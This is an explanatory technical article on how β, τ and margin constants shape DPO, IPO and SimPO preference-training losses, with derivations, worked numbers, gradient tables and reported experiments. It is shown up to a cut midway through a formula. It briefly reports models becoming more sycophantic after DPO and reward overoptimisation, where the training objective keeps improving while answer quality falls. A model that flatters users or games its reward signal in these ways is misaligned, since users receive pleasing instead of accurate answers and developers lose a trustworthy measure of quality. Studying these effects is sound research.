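# How margin and temperature settings affect DPO, IPO, SimPO and related preference losses

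## What direct preference losses are and which constants they contain

Direct preference losses are formulas for training a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. They require no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in May 2023, was the first. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) followed within about a year and altered its formula. Each contains one or two constants that developers must set before training, and good values were not obvious at first. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that people needed until about autumn 2023 to find the data and settings that made DPO work.

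### Where preference training comes in

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on later training, gives the usual order as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates good demonstrations, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the openly documented model families Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 follow this order and use DPO for preference training. In their last stage, a program checks the model's answers and supplies the reward.

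The preference stage involves lighter training than SFT. *WildTrace* (2026) retrained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model stage by stage. SFT took two passes over its data, while DPO took one at a learning rate eighty times smaller. DPO can still have lasting effects. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user to please) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed.

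Developers also use preference tuning to improve a model's abilities, not just its style and manners. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using DPO to add ability beyond what SFT can give. Its developers took completions that were no longer useful as demonstrations and paired them with worse ones, so that the model could learn from the difference. Other recent recipes leave DPO out. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning because a program could check the answers to every prompt in the training data. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports choosing reinforcement learning against a reward model so that the reward would apply to the model's own new answers rather than a fixed set of pairs.

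### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Each item in a preference dataset has a prompt $x$, a preferred ("winning") response $y_w$ and a rejected ("losing") response $y_l$. The labels can come from people or another model. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) made some of their pairs by sampling five responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, scoring them with a ranking model, and keeping the highest-scoring response as $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring as $y_l$.

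A pair records only which answer won. To get from there to a training signal, DPO borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns every response a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on that fact.

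### From a reward to the DPO loss

Before DPO, developers did preference training in two steps, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fitted a reward model to the pairs. Then they trained the language model to earn a high reward without straying far from where it began. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. The second step then maximises

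$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the trained model puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty on this movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model can settle on a few high-reward answers.

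Their contribution was to show that the pairs alone are enough to optimise this objective. The derivation starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution. Some algebra turns it into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by the normalising constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0.1, if one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what it was under the reference model. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt,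 so nobody can compute it for a real language model.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*, a reward that one can read off from two language models. The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it adds the same amount to both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, and $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the probability of the recorded preference, written entirely in quantities that a computer can evaluate. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm produces the DPO loss for one pair:

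$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l\big), \qquad \hat r_i = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected response. Training averages the loss over the dataset. The two routes share an optimum under fairly mild conditions. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this holds even when real preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that a best-fitting set of rewards exists. When one answer wins every comparison, no finite rewards fit best, and this case motivated IPO.

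The choice of reference model also matters. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that produced the responses in the dataset. When that model is unavailable, they fine-tune a substitute on the preferred responses so that the reference resembles the source of the data.

### One pair, with numbers

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected response −55. (These are natural logarithms, summed over all the tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.) The rejected response starts out about 148 times as probable as the preferred one. After some training, the log-probabilities are −58 for the preferred response and −63 for the rejected one.

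| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of preferred response | −60 | −58 |
| Log-probability of rejected response | −55 | −63 |
| Preferred minus rejected | −5 | +5 |
| Log-ratio gap Δ | 0 | 10 |
| βΔ at β = 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| DPO loss, −log σ(βΔ) | 0.693 | 0.313 |

The *log-ratio gap*, Δ, is how much training has increased the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Here the difference rises from −5 to +5, so Δ is 10. Before training, Δ is zero for every pair, whichever response the reference model prefers, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. After training, with β = 0.1, the implicit rewards differ by 1.0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the recorded label a probability of 73.1%, so the loss falls to −log 0.731, or 0.313.

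The loss depends only on the difference between the two values, so −62 and −67 would have given the same loss, even though the preferred response would then have become less probable than it was at the start. Lambert calls this a subtle risk of the method.

### Three losses in one notation

With Δ defined, DPO shrinks to $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. IPO uses the same Δ and does something else with it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues went back to the KL-penalised objective and replaced the reward with the probability that a response wins a comparison, which cannot exceed one. The resulting loss is a squared error:

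$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

IPO's constant τ therefore sets a target for the log-ratio gap. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the gap of 10 for the pair in the table is above the target.

SimPO drops the reference model. Its implicit reward is β times the average log-probability per token, so each response's log-probability gets divided by its length $|y|$. It also subtracts a second constant, the *target margin* γ:

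$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta d - \gamma\right), \qquad d = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

If both responses in the example are 40 tokens long, $d$ after training is 5/40, or 0.125. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the loss is −log σ(0.25 − 0.5), about 0.83. This is higher than log 2 because 0.25 is below the target margin of 0.5.

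Meng and colleagues compared all three losses and searched over the following values, tuning the learning rate separately for each method.

| Loss | Constant | What it does | Values searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β | multiplies the log-ratio gap Δ | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 |
| IPO | τ | sets the target for Δ at 1/(2τ) | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 (targets of 50, 5, 1 and 0.5) |
| SimPO | β | multiplies the per-token gap $d$ | 2.0, 2.5 |
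| SimPO | γ | is subtracted from the reward gap | 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 |

SimPO's β is at least twenty times DPO's, mainly because SimPO averages over tokens while DPO sums over the whole response, and the average is a much smaller number. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) searched β from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO and from 1.0 to 3.5 for a length-normalised version of DPO. A value such as β = 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which loss it was used with.

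Papers also use different symbols for the same constant. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ for the DPO constant usually called β, while Lambert writes IPO's target as 1/(2β). The β in a configuration file for an IPO run may well be τ.

### What "margin" and "temperature" refer to

Papers on preference losses use "margin" for several different quantities. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, uses it for Δ, the log-ratio gap before multiplication by β. Meng and colleagues use "reward margin" for the difference between the two implicit rewards, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses "preference margin" for a gap that already includes β. *Reward gap* is a clearer name for that quantity, which equals βΔ in DPO and β$d$ in SimPO. Meng and colleagues call γ the "target reward margin". The developer chooses γ, but measures the log-ratio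 gap and the reward gap. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) uses "margin" for IPO's 1/(2τ), which is also a chosen target but applies to Δ.

In the worked example, the log-ratio gap is 10, the reward gap is 1.0 under DPO and 0.25 under SimPO, and the target margin is 0.5. The same logged DPO reward gap can reflect very different amounts of change in the model, depending on β. A gap of 1.0 corresponds to Δ = 10 if β is 0.1 and to Δ = 100 if β is 0.01.

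"Temperature" is also ambiguous. Researchers sometimes use it for β, which is set during training and affects the model's weights. The *sampling temperature* is a separate setting, used when a finished model generates text. It divides the scores of the candidate next tokens before they are converted into probabilities, so a low value makes the text more predictable and a high value makes it more varied. It can be changed without retraining. Meng and colleagues used sampling temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9 for one of their benchmarks and 0.8 to generate the answers for their training pairs, but these numbers are unrelated to their values of β.

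### The benchmarks behind most of the results

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each one, and a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the answers. The score is the tested model's win rate, so 50% means parity with the baseline. Judges of this kind favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one GPT-4 model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by asking it to be wordy instead of brief. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the *length-controlled win rate*, which ranged from 41.9% to 51.6% for the same model.

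Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts, many of them technical. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered them from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. A model judge again compares answers, this time against those of an older GPT-4 version. Meng and colleagues report Arena-Hard win rates without correcting for length. They suspect that the lack of correction helped one rival method, which occasionally beat SimPO there with answers about 50% longer.

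GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems, each with a correct answer, that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues collected at OpenAI for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). In preference-training experiments, researchers use it mostly to check whether training has harmed the model. When Meng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 40.3%, but its GSM8K score fell from 68.7% to 49.8%.

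## How β works inside the DPO loss

β entered DPO as the weight on the KL penalty, and many guides still describe it only in that way. In the finished loss it also sets the size of each update and how quickly the training signal fades once a pair is well separated. A developer who lowers β changes all of these together, and published explanations of the constant contradict one another partly for that reason.

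### Temperature and inverse temperature

In the optimal policy, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, β acts as a temperature, as in physics, so raising it reduces the effect of reward differences on the probabilities. In the earlier example, with rewards 0.2 apart and β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplied the reference model's ratio of the two probabilities by 7.4. At β = 1 the factor would be only 1.22, and at β = 0.01 it would be about 485 million. For a fixed reward, a larger β therefore keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference model.

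In the preference model, σ(βΔ), β multiplies instead of dividing, so it is an inverse temperature. When β is large, a small change in the model produces near certainty about the label. For the pair in the worked example, changing β from 0.1 to 0.01 would lower the probability of the recorded preference from 73.1% to 52.5%, and changing it to 1 would raise it to 99.995%.

Both descriptions lead to the same endpoint. Suppose people choose one answer over another 73.1% of the time. The reward gap βΔ then has to equal 1, so a β ten times smaller calls for ten times as much change in the model. (When one answer wins every comparison there is no such endpoint, and the distance the model moves depends on when training stops.)

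Kruzhilov points out that β also combines two quantities that DPO cannot separate, namely the weight λ on the KL penalty and the amount of noise ν in the annotators' judgements. If annotators prefer $y_w$ with probability $\sigma((r_w - r_l)/\nu)$, the DPO derivation gives β = λ/ν. Doubling the penalty weight therefore has the same effect on the loss as halving the noise, so a sweep over β cannot show whether a value works well because of the penalty weight or the label noise.

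### The gradient

Training follows the gradient of the loss. Differentiating −log σ(βΔ) with respect to the log-ratio gap gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's log-probabilities contribute to the change in Δ. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

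The bracketed term is the direction that widens the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. The factor σ(−βΔ) gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is one half at the start of training, approaches 1 for pairs that the model ranks wrongly relative to the reference, and approaches 0 for pairs that it already separates well. Rafailov and colleagues report that removing this weight could make the language model degenerate.

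β appears twice in the expression, once in front and once inside the weight. The table gives the size of the gradient, βσ(−βΔ), for several gaps.

| Log-ratio gap Δ | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.0055 | 0.088 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.012 | about 0 |
| 50 | 0.0038 | 0.00067 | about 0 |
| 100 | 0.0027 | 0.0000045 | about 0 |

A larger β gives stronger updates at first and weaker ones later. At the start of training, β = 0.1 produces a gradient ten times as large as β = 0.01, but once the gap passes about 31, β = 0.1 produces the smaller gradient. By then, the β = 0.1 loss is nearly flat, while the β = 0.01 loss still has more than four fifths of its initial slope.

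The top row matters for mislabelled data, because learning from the other pairs tends to drive a mislabelled pair's gap below zero. At β = 0.1, a pair with a gap of −20 has 7.4 times the gradient of a pair at +20. At β = 0.01, the ratio is only 1.2. This fits the remark in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, that a large β makes updates more sensitive to noisy labels. It also fits Kruzhilov's λ/ν, in which noisier annotation implies a smaller β.

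*SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proved that multiplying the loss by a constant cannot, in general, reproduce the effect of changing β. To match the gradient of a β = 0.1 loss, a β = 0.01 loss would have to be multiplied by 10 when Δ is 0 and by about 0.18 when Δ is 50. The required multiplier changes with Δ, so no fixed weight can supply it.

β has the same two effects in SimPO, where the gradient of the loss with respect to the per-token gap $d$ is −β[1 − σ(β$d$ − γ)]. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives this gradient and observes that raising β strengthens the updates for pairs with negative gaps and makes the gradient shrink faster for well-separated pairs. In IPO, by contrast, the gradient at Δ = 0 is −1/τ, so lowering τ makes the first updates larger.

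### Restraint or pressure

Some sources describe a large β as keeping the trained model close to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues introduce β as the parameter that controls deviation from that policy. OpenAI lets customers set β between 0 and 2 or leave the choice to the platform, and its guide to direct preference optimization calls high values "more conservative" and low values "more aggressive". An older version of *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's manual for an open-source training tool, says that "Higher beta means less divergence from the initial policy."

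Other sources describe β as setting how strongly the preference data changes the model. The current version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes β as controlling "the strength of the preference signal". He et al. associate larger values with stronger updates and smaller values with tighter anchoring to the reference, which is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's wording. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes the slightly worse results with large β to overly aggressive updates.

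Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, offer a way to see how both can be right. They approximate the loss near the starting point, where Δ is small. For DPO the approximation is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\Delta^2$$

The term in Δ rewards a wider gap, and the term in Δ² penalises movement away from the reference in either direction. Raising β tenfold makes the reward ten times as strong and the penalty a hundred times as strong. The approximate loss therefore has its minimum at Δ = 2/β, which shrinks as β rises. The approximation is no longer accurate at that point, however, and the true DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

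The pressure reading therefore concerns the size of the early updates, while the restraint reading concerns how far the model eventually moves. Final accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish between them. The small-model study tuned β on paraphrase detection, found modest differences and attributed them to update strength. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 79.5% to 92.0% as β increased from 0.5 to 3.0, and attributes the gain to a tighter KL constraint. But training also increased from 500 to 2,000 epochs (passes over the data) across the same runs, which could equally explain the improvement.

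Tang and colleagues trained models to summarise text for 20,000 steps at each of a range of β values and measured their KL divergence from the starting model. With the DPO loss, larger values of β tended to keep the model closer to its starting point. The model readily moved a long way at β = 0.01 but stayed near the start at β = 100. This supports the view that β restrains total movement, at least over that range.

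Their analysis also shows why β doesn't reliably control KL divergence. The penalty in the approximation applies to responses in the dataset, whereas KL divergence is an average over responses that the trained model produces, so the model's own answers can drift even if a developer limits movement on the training pairs. Tang and colleagues tracked this penalty and KL divergence during training with a squared loss like IPO's. The two rose together at large β but were less closely linked at small β, where the model moved further.

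### When training stops

Kruzhilov asks how far a model gets in a real training run, with a fixed learning rate and a limited number of steps. The analysis assumes that a pair stops having a useful effect once its gradient falls below a threshold $s$ (Kruzhilov writes τ, but IPO already uses that letter). The threshold stands for everything that makes a weak signal ineffective: the noise from training on small batches, the decay of the learning rate and the end of the run.

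Setting the gradient equal to the threshold gives βσ(−βΔ) = $s$. Since σ(−βΔ) = 1/(1 + $e^{\beta\Delta}$), this rearranges to $e^{\beta\Delta}$ = β/$s$ − 1, and the gap at which the pair stalls is

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{s} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2s$$

The condition on the right comes from the start of training, when the gradient is β/2. For a pair that the model is learning to separate, the gradient never gets larger than this. If β/2 is no greater than $s$, the gradient is too small from the outset to move the model. Kruzhilov calls this range of β a dead zone.

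When β is above 2$s$, raising it has two opposing effects on Δ*. It lifts the gradient further above the threshold, so training can continue for longer, but it also makes the sigmoid flatten at a smaller gap. The first effect dominates just above the dead zone and the second at large β, so Δ* rises and then falls. Setting the derivative of Δ* to zero and substituting $v$ = β/$s$ − 1 gives log $v$ = 1 + 1/$v$. The solution is $v$ ≈ 3.59, so Δ* peaks at β ≈ 4.6$s$.

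Take $s$ = 0.0006. The dead zone ends at β = 0.0012, so β = 0.001 produces no movement because its initial gradient, 0.0005, is below $s$. The stalling gap is about 420 at β = 0.002 and peaks at about 464 near β = 0.0028. It falls to 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1. Above the peak, the formula agrees with the restraint reading. Below the peak, lowering β makes the model move less, contrary to what OpenAI's description would lead users to expect.

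### The experiment

To test this, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the 36,299 training pairs of HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset. Every run used the same learning rate and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter by the gradient times the learning rate. Kruzhilov estimated KL divergence by sampling eight responses to each of 256 validation prompts.

The main comparison used four values of β and five random seeds. Final KL per token peaked at an intermediate β, with values of 0.04 at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. KL at β = 0.002 overtook KL at 0.01 only after the third epoch, as one would expect if a larger β gives stronger updates early and weaker ones late. At the first logged step, the size of the gradient divided by β was constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of β. This follows from the algebra, so it mostly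 confirms that the code implements the formula correctly.

A denser sweep, with fewer seeds for some values, allows a comparison with the stalling formula at $s$ = 0.0006.

| β | Stalling gap from the formula | Measured mean gap | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
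| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The formula gives about the right shape, with a rise, a peak and a long decline, but over most of the range the measured mean is roughly a third of the formula's value. Kruzhilov attributes the difference to the formula describing one idealised pair, while real pairs vary widely. At β = 0.0025, for example, the median gap was 87 and the 95th percentile was 708.

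A model can move even in the dead zone. At β = 0.001 the formula gives no movement, but KL reached 0.35, more than at β = 0.02. Kruzhilov allows for this, since random variation between batches can still move a model when the average signal is weak.

The agreement on the peak's location is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates of $s$ come from the same runs. Kruzhilov obtained $s$ ≈ 0.0006 by dividing the observed peak, about 0.00275, by 4.6, and a fit to the overall shape of the curve gave 0.00064. Kruzhilov acknowledges that this is a consistency check rather than a prediction tested on new data. The rise and fall are visible in the measurements, so they don't depend on the fit.

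Most developers use β values well above this peak. Meng and colleagues, for example, searched DPO values from 0.01 to 0.1, and over that range Kruzhilov's measured KL fell steadily as β rose. At ordinary settings, then, β is better described as a restraint on the total distance a model moves. However, Kruzhilov used models of at most 4 billion parameters and trained them with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so the peak could be at a different β for larger models or full fine-tuning.

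### The learning rate and the optimiser

Under SGD, β and the learning rate are partly interchangeable. Write η for the learning rate and $g$ for the length of the gradient of Δ with respect to the parameters. One step on a single pair then changes the gap by approximately

$$\eta\,g^2\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

At the start of training, σ(−βΔ) is one half for every β, so halving β slows training exactly as halving the learning rate would. Doubling the learning rate compensates. The effects of β and the learning rate differ later because β also determines the gap at which the sigmoid flattens.

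The threshold $s$ also depends on the learning rate. If a pair stalls when its expected change per step falls below some amount ε, then $s$ = ε/(η$g^2$). A higher learning rate lowers the threshold and shifts both the dead zone and the peak towards smaller β, provided that the noise does not rise with the learning rate. The value 0.0006 is therefore specific to one combination of model, data, optimiser and learning rate. A developer who copies β from a paper but changes the learning rate may be on a different part of the curve.

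Most preference training, however, uses an optimiser other than plain SGD. Hugging Face's trainer uses AdamW by default, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients. If β makes every gradient ten times smaller, the estimate also becomes ten times smaller, and the two changes cancel.

The cancellation is not quite complete, because AdamW adds a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to the divisor to avoid division by zero. Let $m$ be the running average of the gradient with the leading β taken out, and $v$ the running average of its square. Kruzhilov shows that the update is

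$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + 10^{-8}/\beta}$$

When $10^{-8}/\beta$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{v}$, the leading β has no visible effect. When it is much larger, the update shrinks in proportion to β, as under SGD. Kruzhilov used training logs to estimate the β at which the added constant halves the update at the start of training. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset of about 61,000 pairs, the estimate was β ≈ 6.5 × $10^{-7}$. For a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, it was about 1.1 × $10^{-5}$. Both estimates fell as training went on and the gradients grew.

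Direct tests with AdamW fit these estimates. On UltraFeedback, runs with β of $10^{-6}$ or less stayed close to the reference model, with a training loss near log 2, while a run at β = 0.001 learned normally. Values between 0.01 and 0.2 are so far above the threshold that someone training with AdamW would never notice the dead zone.

Even when AdamW cancels β's effect on the overall step size, β still determines how much each pair counts relative to the others in its batch. AdamW rescales the batch's combined gradient, so it cannot undo these relative weights. At β = 0.1, a pair at Δ = −20 counts 7.4 times as much as a pair at Δ = +20.

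### Why loss values are not comparable across β

The DPO loss depends on β and the gap Δ only through their product. A run with β = 0.01 and a gap of 100 has a loss of 0.313. So does a run with β = 0.02 and a gap of 50, although its model has widened the gap only half as far. A run with β = 0.001 and a gap of 100 has a loss of 0.644, which is so close to the untrained value of 0.693 that on a loss chart the model would look as if it had barely learned anything.

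Kruzhilov shows how misleading this can be with two UltraFeedback runs, again using Qwen3-4B and SGD. One had β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other had β = 0.02 and half that learning rate, so their product was the same. The results are averages over four seeds after six epochs.

| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation DPO loss | 0.5210 | 0.5219 |
| KL per token | 0.814 | 0.278 |
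| Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | 48.6% | 62.4% |

The losses differ by less than 0.001, but the KL divergences differ by a factor of about three and the win rates by about 14 percentage points. The model with the larger KL divergence has the lower win rate. The win rates can be compared with each other but not with published AlpacaEval 2 scores, because the judge was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct instead of the usual GPT-4 Turbo.

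With equal products of β and learning rate, both runs widen the gap Δ at about the same speed at first, so the run with the larger β has the larger βΔ and the lower loss early on. After half an epoch, the losses were 0.5662 at β = 0.02 and 0.5727 at β = 0.01. The run with the larger β then slows down because its sigmoid flattens sooner, and the other run catches up in βΔ by widening its gap further. As a result, the validation losses never differed by more than about 0.005 from the first epoch onwards.

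This catching up is common but not guaranteed. Kruzhilov found it again on HelpSteer3, where KL differed about tenfold, and with a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, where KL differed six- to eightfold. The HelpSteer3 ratio is imprecise because it comes from one seed and has a very small KL in the denominator. On HH-RLHF, the losses stayed visibly apart for much of training. Even so, it follows from the formula that equal losses at different β do not imply equal models.

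A developer cannot choose β by picking the run with the lowest validation loss, because that run may be the one that has learned least. In AdamW runs on HelpSteer3, the run at β = 0.015 had the lowest standard DPO loss on validation data, but it separated preferred from rejected responses less well than the runs at smaller β.

Better diagnostics are easy to get. Hugging Face's trainer logs the average implicit rewards with β already included, so dividing the logged reward gap by β recovers Δ. It also logs the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, which for a given model is the same at any β because β scales the reward gap without changing its sign. Kruzhilov compares runs by computing −log σ on the plain difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, with the multiplier fixed at 1 for every run. None of these replaces measuring KL on the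 model's own answers.

### The centred-softplus loss

Kruzhilov proposes rewriting DPO so that β no longer sets the size of the updates. The new loss subtracts the starting value, log 2, and divides by β:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{c}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \log 2}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{c}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

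Softplus is the name of the function log(1 + $e^x$), and "centred" refers to the shift that makes the loss zero when Δ is zero. The gradient now starts at one half for every β. Applying the same stopping rule as before, with the threshold $s$ now compared against σ(−βΔ), gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-s}{s}$$

Under this formula, a smaller β always allows a wider gap for any threshold below one half, with no dead zone or peak. This is expected if β acts as a restraint.

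The rewriting also makes training possible at β = 0, where the ordinary DPO loss is constant and has no gradient. As β approaches zero, the centred loss approaches −Δ/2. Its gradient with respect to Δ is then the same for every pair, however well the model already separates it, so the loss has no lower bound and does not slow the growth of the gap. Kruzhilov found training at β = 0 less stable than at any positive value and presents it as a limiting case, not a recommended setting. As β approaches infinity, the loss approaches max(−Δ, 0), which ignores every pair with a positive gap.

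Subtracting a constant from a loss and dividing by a positive number do not change which model minimises it, so the centred version has the same optimum as DPO, and Kruzhilov does not claim a better one. Under SGD, it also follows the same training path if the developer multiplies the standard learning rate by β. In a check on HelpSteer3 with eight pairs of runs, the average length-controlled win rate was 54.7% for standard DPO and 55.5% for the centred loss, a difference well within the variation between seeds. With AdamW at ordinary values of β, dividing by β should have little effect on training because the optimiser already cancels a constant factor.

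The remaining benefit is that centred loss curves make large differences in movement easier to spot. In a three-epoch version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the centred training losses ended at −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02, where the standard losses had almost coincided. The centred values still depend on β, so Kruzhilov's description of them as comparable across β is too strong. At a gap of 100, the centred loss is about −38 for β = 0.01 and −28 for β = 0.02. Anyone who wants to know how far two models have moved still has to measure Δ or KL directly.

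## What happens to models when β is varied

The formulas for β predict how far a model moves from the reference model, but not whether its answers improve. To test that, researchers train the same model at several values of β and have a judge compare the results. As the model moves away from the reference model, its answers usually get better and then get worse. The β at which they start to get worse varies considerably between models and datasets, and several published sweeps cover too narrow a range of β to find it.

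### Overoptimisation

Researchers already knew this pattern from RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained a second, imperfect reward model on its labels. They then optimised against the second model and tracked the gold score. Optimising the imperfect score too far can lower the gold score. This is overoptimisation, in which the training objective keeps improving while the quality of the answers falls.

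Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO is prone to reward overoptimization even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related loss that is zero once βΔ reaches 1. For each combination of model size and loss, they used seven values of β to get models at a range of distances from the reference. They trained each model for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using the RMSprop optimiser and a learning rate of 5 × $10^{-7}$. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

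For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence, peaked and fell. The team fitted a curve that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and two fitted constants $a$ and $b$, it is

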